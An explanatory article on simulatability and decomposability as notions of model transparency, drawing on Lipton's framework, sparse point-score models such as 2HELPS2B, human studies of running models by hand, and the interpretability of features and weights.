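# Simulatability and decomposability: two notions of model transparency

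## What the two notions mean and where they come from

People who build, buy or regulate machine-learning models often ask for transparent ones, meaning roughly that a person can understand how they work. Simulatability and decomposability are two more precise notions of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation, and decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning that a person can grasp. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton described both under these names in a 2016 workshop paper, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Small models with familiar inputs tend to have both properties, so the two are easy to confuse.

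### A small linear model

Imagine a model that estimates what a house will sell for, in thousands of dollars, from three facts about it:

price = 50 + (3 × floor area in square metres) + (15 × number of bathrooms) − (1 × age in years)

For a 30-year-old house of 100 square metres with two bathrooms, this gives 50 + 300 + 30 − 30 = 350, a prediction of $350,000.

Floor area, number of bathrooms and age are the model's features, or input variables. The numbers 3, 15 and −1 are its weights, which are also called coefficients in linear models. The weights and the starting value of 50 together make up the model's parameters. The model is linear because it only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to the starting value.

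A computer sets the weights in training. It takes records of past sales, each pairing a house's features with the price the buyer paid, and searches for the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to those prices, in the hope that the same weights will also work for houses outside the records. After training, the weights are fixed. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as such a fixed function from inputs to predictions, and holds that machine-learning models differ from classical ones such as Newton's laws only in size. A neural network fits the same definition. It passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums like the one above, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and the largest networks have many billions of weights.

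Now suppose the sales records hold 200 features for each house and training gives 197 of them a weight of exactly zero. The model uses only the other three, so it is sparse, meaning that few of its weights are non-zero. Ordinary training rarely produces a sparse model because almost every feature gets some small weight. Lasso, a variant of linear regression, penalises large weights in a way that sets many of them to zero.

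### Three levels of transparency

Lipton looks for transparency in three places: the entire model, its individual components and the algorithm that trained it.

Simulatability is a property of the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input data and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The house-price model easily meets this standard because it requires only three multiplications and three additions or subtractions. Lipton also gives a stricter version, in which a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". This is arguably a different demand, because a patient person can work through a long calculation line by line without ever holding all of it in mind. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human patience and memory are limited enough that people could disagree about it only within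 a few orders of magnitude.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. In the house-price model, the weight of 15 means that an extra bathroom adds $15,000 to the predicted price if floor area and age stay the same. Lipton's example is a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, where one point in the tree might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. He notes that the requirement also covers the inputs, so it rules out some models whose features are anonymous or heavily engineered (computed from the raw data by a complicated procedure). If the supplier of the sales records had replaced the column name "number of bathrooms" with "column 17", the arithmetic would be just as easy, but nobody could say what the weight of 15 meant.

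Lipton has reservations about decomposability because a model's weights can look more meaningful than they are. They depend on which other features the model includes. In his example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A likely reason is that frail people get vaccinated more often, so in a model with no record of frailty, the weight on vaccination partly reflects frailty. A user who read a positive weight as the effect of the vaccine would have an intuitive but wrong explanation.

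Algorithmic transparency, the last of the three, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but deep neural networks had no comparable guarantee when Lipton wrote. This matters to someone retraining a model on new data, but a person who has the finished house-price formula doesn't need it to work out a prediction or understand the formula's parts.

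### The claim about linear models

Lipton drew these distinctions because he distrusted the common saying that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes. He had first attacked it as a doctoral student in a KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. To check roughly how common the saying was, he searched Google for "neural network black box" and got about 2.4 million results. The same search for logistic regression (a linear model that uses a fixed curve to turn its total into a probability) gave 600,000, and he reported that most of those pages mentioned it only as the interpretable alternative. Search counts are weak evidence, but people did hold this view, and it had consequences in hospitals.

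In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate models, on one dataset by a wide margin, but the project chose logistic regression for use on real patients. A separate, rule-based model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, which was true in the data only because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but an expert could find the weight on asthma and change it. Nobody could tell what similar patterns the neural networks might have learned. Although nobody in the project spelled it out, "intelligible" meant that a doctor could judge and correct the single weight on a familiar feature, which is decomposability. It did not require that anyone be able to run the whole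 model by hand.

Lipton objects that people extend the verdict from cases like this to linear models in general. He finds it uncontroversial that linear models are superior in algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with very many inputs loses simulatability, and one with heavily engineered features loses decomposability. He also refuses to call linear models, rule lists or decision trees interpretable as such, because a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

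He cites one of his own experiments to illustrate the loss of decomposability. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, predicted 128 diagnoses for children in intensive care from 13 measurements such as heart rate and blood pH. They first gave logistic regression 936 inputs, each with a plain meaning: the hourly values and markers for hours in which a value was missing. The model scored 0.824, where 1 is perfect and predicting from how common each diagnosis is scores 0.713. They then replaced the hourly values with 1,040 hand-made summaries, such as the slope of a measurement over the last twelve hours of the stay and how often it switched between recorded and missing. The score rose to 0.847. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step, reached 0.873 using only the hourly values and the missing-value markers.

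The two linear models are nearly the same size, and both are impractical to run by hand, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of changing the kind of input. That change closed about half of the gap to the network. The loss of meaning is only partial, though, because each summary can still be put into words. But it is very hard to say what the weight on one summary means when the model contains 79 others of the same heart rate, many of them overlapping.

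Lipton suggests that the choice between linear and deep models is often a trade-off between algorithmic transparency and decomposability, since deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed features. This seems to overstate how decomposable deep networks are. Under his definition, every input, parameter and calculation must have a meaning, so using raw inputs meets only part of the requirement. A network that takes in raw heart rates may still turn them, one layer later, into quantities that no doctor could name.

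The habit that he criticised has outlived his paper. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, observe that much work still treats regression models and decision trees as explainable by assumption, and they argue that a large regression model may not be explainable at all while a sparse neural network could be. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make a similar complaint about linear models, decision trees and other "interpretable" types: researchers rarely state what interpretations these models are supposed to allow. The vagueness extends well beyond linear models. When Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences, only 11% contained any formal definition of what they were trying to achieve. (A language model did the reading, and its answers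 agreed with the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample, so the figure is approximate.)

### The older idea of intelligibility

Lipton names a predecessor of decomposability in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, by Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012). They wanted models that were more accurate than linear ones but that people could still read. By interpretability they meant that users can understand what each feature contributes. They used generalized additive models (GAMs), which replace each feature's weight with a curve and add up the curves. In one of their examples, a GAM predicts the strength of concrete. The curve for cement is almost straight, but those for water and the age of the concrete bend, so the slopes of a plain linear model would give a misleading picture of both. Because a GAM only adds the curves together, a user can plot and study each one separately.

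Lou and his co-authors ranked linear models as the most intelligible, additive models next, and models that combine features freely last. Lipton cites their paper both as the source of the idea behind decomposability and as an example of the claim about linear models that he questions. Near the end of the paper, Lou and his co-authors concede that even linear models lose intelligibility once they have hundreds of terms. Their word "intelligibility" thus covered two separate concerns, the size of a model and whether a user can understand what one feature contributes. Lipton calls the first simulatability and the second decomposability.

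Lipton also made the meaning of the inputs an explicit condition. Lou and colleagues ask whether a user can see what each feature contributes, and they largely take it for granted that the feature itself means something, as cement and water do. Later authors do not always keep Lipton's condition. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, a 2026 paper that adopts both of his notions as design criteria, keeps it by requiring that each part have a clear meaning for a human and that one can inspect its contribution in isolation. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, require only that one can analyse the components independently. By that standard they classify linear models, including lasso, as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable, although Lipton had used lasso to illustrate simulatability.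 The house-price model with its anonymous column 17 would meet their standard, since one can analyse that column's weight separately from the others, but it would fail Lipton's.

Physicists have drawn a similar distinction under other names. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and how it reaches its output, and "explainability" for connecting what it has learned to existing scientific knowledge. This matches Lipton's division only loosely, because their "interpretability" includes identifying what parts of a model represent.

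### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Everything so far concerns transparency, or how a model works. Post-hoc explanation instead draws further information from a finished model, often without revealing how it works inside. For example, a heat map may mark the pixels that most affect an image's label, or a diagnostic system may display earlier patients who resemble the present one. Lipton remarks that if humans count as interpretable at all, it is in this way, since people may reach a decision by one process and explain it by quite another. Post-hoc explanation lets people keep an accurate but opaque model, but Lipton also stresses that an explanation can be plausible and misleading. The word "simulatability" has since acquired a second meaning in this area. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations.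 "Output prediction" is a better name for this, because a person may do it well without carrying out any of the model's arithmetic.

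## Running a model by hand, and what sparsity does for it

To run a model by hand, a person has to read the inputs, look up the weights, do the arithmetic and keep track of intermediate numbers that later steps use. The amount of each kind of work depends on the model's type and size, and sparsity reduces some kinds more than others.

### Counting the steps

Making a prediction with a linear model that has k non-zero weights takes k multiplications and k additions or subtractions. The house-price model has k = 3, so a prediction takes six steps. If training had given all 200 features in the sales records some small weight, a prediction would take 400 steps. In either case, the person has little to remember, because they can add each product to a running total and then forget the product.

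Decision trees are even easier to run by hand. At each question the person reads one input, compares it with a threshold and moves on, so a path through ten questions takes ten comparisons. The person doesn't have to multiply anything and only has to remember their place in the tree.

In a neural network the work grows much faster, because each unit computes its own weighted sum of everything in the layer before. A network with two inputs, two middle layers of three units each, and one output needs six multiplications for the first layer, nine for the second and three for the output. Those 18 multiplications come with 18 additions, and each of the six middle units also replaces its total with zero if it is negative. That makes 42 steps, against four for a linear model with the same two inputs. The person must also write down three intermediate numbers after each middle layer, since every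 unit in the next layer uses all of them. For a network with a billion weights, doing one multiplication a second without a break would take almost 32 years.

Lipton points out that a model can be large even when a single run of it is short, and suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on total size and the other on the length of a run. A full decision tree with ten levels of questions contains 1,023 questions, but any one case passes through only ten of them. A doctor could check one patient's result in a minute or two but could not contemplate the entire tree at once, which is Lipton's stricter demand. The distinction hardly matters for linear models and ordinary neural networks, because every run uses every weight.

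### How lasso removes steps

Lasso lowers k by making weights costly during training. Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that give the smallest squared error on the records. Lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds a second term:

minimise (1/2n) × Σ (actual price − predicted price)² + γ × Σ |weight|

The first sum runs over the n past sales and the second over the features. The modeller chooses γ, the strength of the penalty. At γ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and larger values remove more features.

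The penalty produces exact zeros. The reason is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, because each weight can then be treated separately. Suppose ordinary regression gives a feature a weight of 0.4. If lasso raised that weight from zero, the error term would at first fall at a rate of 0.4, while the penalty would rise at a rate of γ. When γ is 0.5, the penalty would rise faster than the error fell, so the weight stays at zero. If the ordinary weight is 4, lasso reduces it by γ, to 3.5. Four features with ordinary weights of 4, 1.5, 0.4 and −0.2 therefore get lasso weights of 3.5, 1, 0 and 0, and k falls from four to two.

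Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, would halve all four weights with the same γ and still leave the person with four multiplications. It would not remove any weight, because the square of a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The example also shows a side effect, which is that lasso shrinks the weights it keeps. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, object that the absolute size of the weights only stands in for what the modeller cares about, the number of non-zero ones. Lasso is guaranteed to find the best sparse model only under conditions that real data rarely meet. Their alternative, SLIM, counts the features directly:

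minimise (share of training cases misclassified) + C × (number of features used)

It also restricts the weights to whole numbers in a small range, such as −10 to 10. C is the most training accuracy the modeller will give up to drop one feature. At C = 0.01, a feature stays only if it raises accuracy by more than one percentage point. But the computer must search over combinations of whole numbers, which can be slow on large datasets, whereas lasso's penalty keeps the problem easy to solve.

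### Point scores

Restricting weights to whole numbers makes each step easier, which sparsity alone does not. A model with three weights like 0.3172 is as sparse as one with weights of 1, 1 and 2, but most people would want a calculator to run the first. Doctors, courts and lenders have long used risk scores with whole-number weights. In CHADS₂, which a panel of experts drew up to assess stroke risk, a patient gets one point for each of four conditions, such as having diabetes or being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

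Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, make probably the strongest case for models of this size. They argue that users can make predictions quickly without a computer, see what happens when several inputs change, and override the result for good reasons. Their method, RiskSLIM, learns such scores from data. With Massachusetts General Hospital they used it to predict which intensive-care patients would have a seizure within 24 hours, from 5,427 brain-wave recordings with 87 input variables. The resulting score, called 2HELPS2B, uses six of them:

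| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any listed brain-wave pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| At least one of three particular patterns (LPD, LRDA or BIPD) | 1 |
| A pattern with fast or sharp activity superimposed | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A total of 0 means a risk below 5%. Totals of 1 to 5 mean 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, and anything higher means more than 95%. A patient with epileptiform discharges, an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic discharges gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, so the predicted risk is 73%. The model is a logistic regression whose risks follow 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)), but there are so few possible totals that a short lookup table can replace the formula.

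Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on six public datasets, limiting it to five features with whole-number weights between −5 and 5, and compared it with six other ways of building point scores. They measured how well each score ranked cases, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. RiskSLIM ranked cases best on five of the six datasets, and its predicted risks also came closest to the observed ones on five of the six. Its ranking score was 0.989 for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones with five of 113 features, but only 0.699 for predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested. These comparisons are all between small scores, so they don't show how much accuracy a larger model would add.

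The usual shortcut, training a sparse model and then rounding its weights, can go badly wrong. On data from a bank's telemarketing campaign, plain rounding set every weight to zero. The resulting model was trivial to run by hand, but it gave all 41,188 people the same prediction.

The seizure score also shows that arithmetic may be the smallest part of the work. Adding six small numbers takes seconds, but filling in the first line of the table can mean checking a brain-wave recording for many patterns, which neurologists train extensively to do. The hospital's doctors later asked for an easier version, with at most four inputs and no more than two frequency thresholds to check for any one pattern. A spam filter that Ustun and Rudin built on one of the public datasets has only five weights, but one multiplies the frequency of dollar signs in the message, so a person would also have to count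 characters before starting on the sum.

### How large is too large?

Nobody has a principled answer to how many features a model can have and still be run by hand. Ustun and Rudin give ten features as an example of a limit a modeller might impose. In their later benchmarks they try every limit from two to ten, which they describe as the range of sizes used in practice. For the seizure score, the limit was first six, so that physicians could easily validate the model, and then four, so that it would be easy to validate and use in intensive care. These limits come from custom and the wishes of particular users, not from measurements of what people can do.

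An arbitrary limit does less harm if the modeller knows how much it reduces performance. RiskSLIM can often prove that no other risk score satisfying the same constraints fits the training data better, so a user can compare the best models under two different limits. When the hospital moved from six inputs to four and added its other conditions, the ranking score fell only from 0.819 to 0.801. The best rival method reached about 0.75 under the same conditions. The doctors could use figures like these to decide whether the convenience was worth the drop, although the figures don't show that four is the right number.

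Counting features also treats all models of the same size as equally easy. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) assume that people take in a model piece by piece, and define its complexity as the smallest number of pieces needed to build it. For a linear model this is the number of non-zero weights, and for a decision tree the number of questions. They then show that this count is incomplete, using a model that estimates a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, with both measurements on a standardised scale. If someone explains the height term first, the average squared error falls from 2.04 to 1.13, then to 0.25 when the weight term is added. If the weight term comes first, the error rises to 4.74, because on its own that term implies that heavier children are younger. The order therefore matters to someone who wants to follow the model, though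 not to someone who only wants to run it.

Their count for trees measures total size, so the ten-level tree from earlier scores 1,023, but it would score ten if they measured the length of one run. Which measure better reflects difficulty depends on what the person is trying to do, and is partly an empirical question.

### What happened when people tried

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured how well people could run models by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and paid them $3.50 each. They analyzed results from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order.

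The models had between two and five inputs, named only a to e so that knowledge of a subject could not help, which means that participants ran models whose inputs meant nothing to them. The researchers had planned a version with ten inputs, but dropped it when pilot participants took too long. Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression they filled in a worksheet, multiplying across each line, adding down the column and typing the total into a formula to get a yes or a no. The network came as a series of similar worksheets, one for each layer. (The written description mentions one middle layer, but the worksheet printed in the paper has two, and its steps are the 42 counted above plus the final formula.)

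In the second task, which the researchers call the "what if" task, participants saw the same model with one input slightly changed and had to say what the new answer would be. Their earlier calculations stayed on the screen, but they had no blanks for redoing them. The researchers chose the cases so that random guessing would be right half the time on either task.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
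|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

On the original input, participants did better than chance with all three types of model. They did significantly better with trees than with the other two, but the difference between logistic regression and the network was not significant. Slack and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two worksheets looked so alike. On the changed input, participants again did best with trees. They did significantly better with logistic regression than with the network, where their results were indistinguishable from guessing. The order was the same for getting both tasks right, and every difference was significant.

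The researchers conclude that trees and logistic regression are "locally interpretable", meaning that people can do both tasks, and that neural networks are not. This is generous to logistic regression. If everyone either completed the calculation correctly or guessed, its 64% correct answers would mean that only about 27% of participants completed it, compared with 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. The true shares could be lower, since an arithmetic mistake often doesn't change a yes-or-no answer. The results were this low even though the models had at most five inputs and the worksheets supplied every weight and had a space for every intermediate result. Motivation may explain part of this, because a lawyer checking a client's score would presumably take more care than someone earning $3.50.

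Slack and colleagues also preregistered the prediction that more operations would mean more time and more errors. They counted the operations a computer performs in one run. In a tree, each question takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended and making the comparison), and the end of the path takes two more. A path through five questions therefore takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32. Time rose with the count on the original input, on the changed input and on the two combined, and some people spent more than half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suggest that people may struggle with any model above about 100 operations. But no tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the difficulty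 could be specific to networks.

In another series of experiments, more complex rules made people slower but had no significant effect on how often they were right, according to Slack and colleagues' summary of the results, which cover 900 people in six studies. The experiments, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), used decision sets, which are collections of rules that each assign an output to certain combinations of inputs. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts the reader had to keep in mind, and how often terms were repeated. Participants had to work out the output for a given input, verify an output already filled in, or say whether a change to the input would alter the output. Half of the experiments concerned recipes and half medical treatment.

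The two findings are compatible. Following rules involves no arithmetic, and people can often make up for extra complexity by taking longer, at least at the sizes a short survey can test. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report from the same line of work, had 600 participants, used surveys of 10 to 12 questions, and analysed response times only for correct answers. If complexity slows people down before it makes them less accurate, Lipton was right to include "reasonable time" in his definition.

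### From running a model to guessing its output

A decision set can be the model itself or a simplified description of another model. A person who follows the rules is running the model in the first case, but in the second is only predicting the other model's output, and the prediction will be wrong wherever the description is inaccurate. An experimenter who records only the answers cannot tell running from predicting, which probably helps explain why one word came to cover both.

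*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* credits the second sense, output prediction, to work by Kim and colleagues from 2016, the year of Lipton's paper. Output prediction can test explanations for models of any size, including ones that nobody could run by hand. In the apartment-price experiments described in a later section, for instance, participants had to guess a model's price estimates. Human studies are expensive, and since about 2020 some researchers have used language models in place of the participants.

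This automated version has a serious weakness. The 2026 paper tested it on classifiers that sort texts, for example by the writer's emotion or a person's profession. A language model, the simulator, received a description of the task and, in most conditions, some examples of the classifier's decisions with explanations. It then had to predict the classifier's decisions on new texts. The researchers picked these texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

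On several datasets the simulator scored above 0.7 with no examples and no explanations. It must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier, presumably because the same texts misled both. Adding explanations brought only small gains with three of the four simulators, and with the fourth the pattern reversed. In one comparison among dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor", yet the average score was 0.712 for both. The paper suggests that the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves. This fits the finding that explanations helped most when the task was hard, as with telling anger from annoyance. The paper adds that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations.

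An earlier remedy was to replace the class names with labels like "Class 1", so that the simulator could not rely on what it already knew. The 2026 paper shows that this creates a different loophole. The researchers invented a worthless explanation that only names the class the classifier chose. With the class names hidden, it beat every real explanation method because it revealed what each label stood for. They recommend including such an explanation as a check in every test of this kind, and using more cases that the classifier gets wrong. All four simulators were small by current standards. A stronger one might use explanations better, but it would also be better at the task without them.

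None of this counts against simulatability in Lipton's sense. Someone who works through 2HELPS2B gets the model's output by following its scoring rules, and would get it just as reliably if those rules made no sense. Correct output prediction doesn't guarantee that someone has followed the model, since they may have guessed from knowledge of the task.

### Foreseeing without calculating

Philosophers of science have a third idea of what it is to grasp a model. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". De Regt later made this idea central to his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible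 in some other way. The criterion is also relative to context, because what scientists can foresee depends on their skills.

Someone can run a model by hand and still lack this kind of grasp. Suppose a model takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 3.9 × x × (1 − x) ten times in a row. This takes 30 easy steps, compared with 400 for the dense house-price model. But if x starts at 0.40 the result is about 0.12, and if it starts at 0.41 the result is about 0.96. Hardly anyone could have said in advance whether the small increase would raise or lower the result. Conversely, nobody would want to run the dense house-price model by hand, but if all 200 of its weights were positive, anyone could see that increasing any feature would raise the predicted price.

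Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, applies the criterion to machine learning. He asks how well people can grasp the relation between a model's inputs and outputs, setting aside how the model computes those outputs. Sparsity helps with this too. People may be able to grasp a small tree or a sparse linear model even when there are very many possible inputs, because they can ignore every input the model doesn't use. But they grasp the two types in different ways. In a linear model, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so people who know how the model behaves at one point know how it behaves at every point. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions with a fixed prediction in each, and people can't infer the prediction in one region from the prediction in another.

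In the "what if" task of Slack and colleagues, participants did better with trees than with logistic regression, by 77% to 62%, although this analysis might suggest that linear models would do well. The task comes close to de Regt and Dieks's criterion because people answered without redoing the calculation. One likely reason for the result is that they had to say whether the final answer would be yes or no. With a tree, they could see whether the changed input crossed a threshold on the path. With logistic regression, they could easily see which way the total would move, but they needed at least a rough calculation to judge whether it would move far enough to change the answer.

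## Giving every part a meaning: inputs, weights and calculations

A person can understand part of a model without being able to run the whole model or predict what it will do. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that someone who analyses a model's components must be able to interpret each one, but need not understand the whole model. For example, anyone can say what the weight on bathrooms does in the dense house-price model, even though few people would work through its 400 steps. Lipton's definition of decomposability covers inputs, parameters and calculations, and what counts as an intuitive meaning differs for each.

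### Inputs

An input has a meaning if it refers to something its reader knows. This may sound like a matter of good labels, but Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, found that a clear label is often not enough. From their work with users in five fields, they drew up a list of properties that a feature may need. Their examples come from an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed:

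| Property | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the reader knows | x12 |
| Human-worded | The phrasing most natural to the reader | "Color is blue: true" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Normalised horsepower |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe that the feature is related to the outcome | Color |
| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | "Quality", a composite score |
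| Simulatable | Enough information to recompute the feature from the raw data | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be an average or a trend |

The last row applies Lipton's simulatability to a single feature instead of a model. The list also includes abstract concepts, which experts build from several raw features. Three other properties on the list concern only the model. A feature should help predict the outcome, be in a format the model accepts, and have the exact form the developers intended. The engineered feature x12 has all three of these properties but means nothing to a reader.

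Lipton's condition on inputs seems to cover the first three rows of the table. "Meaningful" goes further, because it concerns how the feature relates to the outcome. For example, a reader can know what a car's color is without knowing why it would affect the car's top speed.

Researchers seldom say which of these properties they mean. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mention machine learning and use the phrase "interpretable feature" or an equivalent. Only 30 of the 106 papers they found gave even a brief definition or a way to measure the property. Seven of those 30 defined interpretable features as features that people had chosen or designed, or similar ones. Another four defined them by contrast with features that nobody can interpret, such as the internal features of neural networks. Of the 49 papers that claimed to produce interpretable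 features, only 18 said concretely what that meant.

### A model with plainly worded features

The same group's work on child welfare shows that features described in plain language can still confuse people. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. These screeners decide which reports of suspected child abuse the county should investigate, and usually spend five to ten minutes on a case. The county was introducing a lasso model trained on 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and past involvement with the courts. The model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and converts this into a score from 1 to 20.

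The researchers built a tool that lists how much each feature raised or lowered the score. Thirteen screeners tried it on written case descriptions and completed 73 case analyses. They rated the list as helpful in 92% of them, far more often than any other display in the tool, but they also ran into several problems with the features:

- The tool showed more than 400 features, many of which had a weight of zero or close to it. One screener asked to see only the ones that mattered.
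- True-or-false features were hard to read. "Child has siblings: false" took more effort than "child does not have siblings".
- The model included the child's age as a number and also a separate feature for each age band. The list could show a large contribution from the age band and none from the age itself.
- Some features seemed to have nothing to do with risk, such as whether the family received food aid. One screener saw that missing dates of birth for both parents lowered the score considerably, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

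Zytek and colleagues conclude that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves rather than the type of model or explanation, even though people had selected the features by hand and described them in natural language. The examples are convincing, but "most" is the researchers' own reading of comments from a small group. When they asked screeners what had made them trust the model less, only two of the 12 answers they tabulated were about confusing information. In most of the others, screeners thought that the score seemed wrong, or that the model had ignored something important or given a factor the wrong importance. One of the two complaints about confusion was that the tool contradicted the case description. This may have been an artefact of the study, which combined real descriptions with artificial feature values to protect privacy.

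The missing dates of birth are the most instructive case for decomposability. Everyone knew what the feature referred to, so it was clear as an input. The screener could also see how it affected the score, but didn't know why it had that effect, and better wording would not have supplied a reason.

### Meaning depends on the reader

Zytek's group also worked in other fields, where readers differed in what they found meaningful. People who teach online courses preferred broad concepts such as "participation", which combines the hours of video a student watched with the number of homework attempts. Six clinicians who used a model to predict complications after heart surgery wanted less summarising, and found a patient's average heart rate less useful than the original signal. Security analysts looking for infected computers preferred the raw network logs to features such as the number of failed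 requests, because they would have to check the logs anyway.

Zytek and colleagues link these preferences to people's roles. Developers mostly want to see features in the exact form the model uses, because they are trying to improve its performance. People who use the model to make decisions, or who are affected by those decisions, more often need features described in terms of their own work or lives. Whether a model is decomposable therefore depends on who is trying to understand it. A model that uses blood pH could be decomposable for a doctor but not for the patient.

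Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that experts and laypeople need different explanations, but objects to letting the audience decide what counts as a good one. An explanation must still draw on facts about the model, so meaning isn't a matter of taste. He suggests giving laypeople a simplified account and access to an expert who can tell them what it leaves out, and admits that this takes far more resources than giving everyone the same simplified account.

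Translating features for a particular audience can hide how a model uses them. In the child-welfare tool, the researchers merged the age bands into one entry and added up their contributions, and the total was still correct. But Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer whose model raises the predicted risk of reoffending for Black people, and who puts race into a broad category called "socioeconomic factors". Readers would understand every entry on the screen but would not learn how the model uses race. Anyone judging whether such a model is decomposable would need to see the features it actually uses and how the display groups them.

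### Weights

A weight has a meaning if a reader can turn it into a statement of the form "one more unit of this feature adds this much to the prediction, if the other features stay the same". In the house-price model, the statement about bathrooms is true of every house because adding a bathroom doesn't change the terms for floor area and age, so they cancel out when one prediction is subtracted from the other. But each part of such a statement can cause problems.

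The unit has to be familiar to the reader. The earlier model of a child's age, 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, uses standardised measurements, so one unit of height is one standard deviation, and few parents could say how many centimetres that is. Zytek and colleagues recommend converting such features back to their original scale before displaying them.

The condition that other features stay the same is easy to forget. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that a feature's weight differs from the slope of a plot of the outcome against that feature alone. Suppose houses with an extra bathroom are also, on average, 20 square metres larger. The model will then predict prices that are on average $75,000 higher for three-bathroom houses than for two-bathroom houses of the same age (15 + 3 × 20 = 75, in thousands of dollars), although the weight for bathrooms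 is only 15. (Correlated features also affect the weights learned in training, as a later section explains.) In the child-welfare model, the condition can be impossible to meet, because a child's age cannot change from six months to two years while the feature "less than 1 year old" stays true. One screener who experimented with changing the inputs was unsure whether the related features would change automatically.

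The phrase "adds so much to the prediction" also needs care when the model predicts a probability. In the seizure score 2HELPS2B, going from zero points to one raises the risk by about 7 percentage points, while going from two to three raises it by 23. Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7 for every patient, but a change in odds is less intuitive.

Even the house-price model has a parameter without a sensible meaning. Its starting value of 50 is the predicted price of a new house with no floor area and no bathrooms. The modeller can fix this by measuring each feature from a typical house:

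price = 350 + 3 × (floor area − 100) + 15 × (bathrooms − 2) − 1 × (age − 30)

This formula gives the same predictions as the original, but its starting value is now the price of a 30-year-old house with 100 square metres and two bathrooms. So whether a parameter has a meaning can depend on how the model is written.

### Calculations, and how to read a curve

A calculation has a meaning if a person can describe what it does in terms of the problem. In a decision tree, a doctor can immediately put each question into words, and a point further down the tree stands for all patients who gave a certain series of answers, such as those over 65 with high blood pressure and no earlier stroke. Räz notes that this is an advantage of building trees by repeated splitting. If a model could divide the cases into arbitrary regions, some would be complicated to describe, whereas repeated splitting gives every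 region a description. But each question adds a condition to the description, so after ten questions the group may be hard to picture even though every condition is clear.

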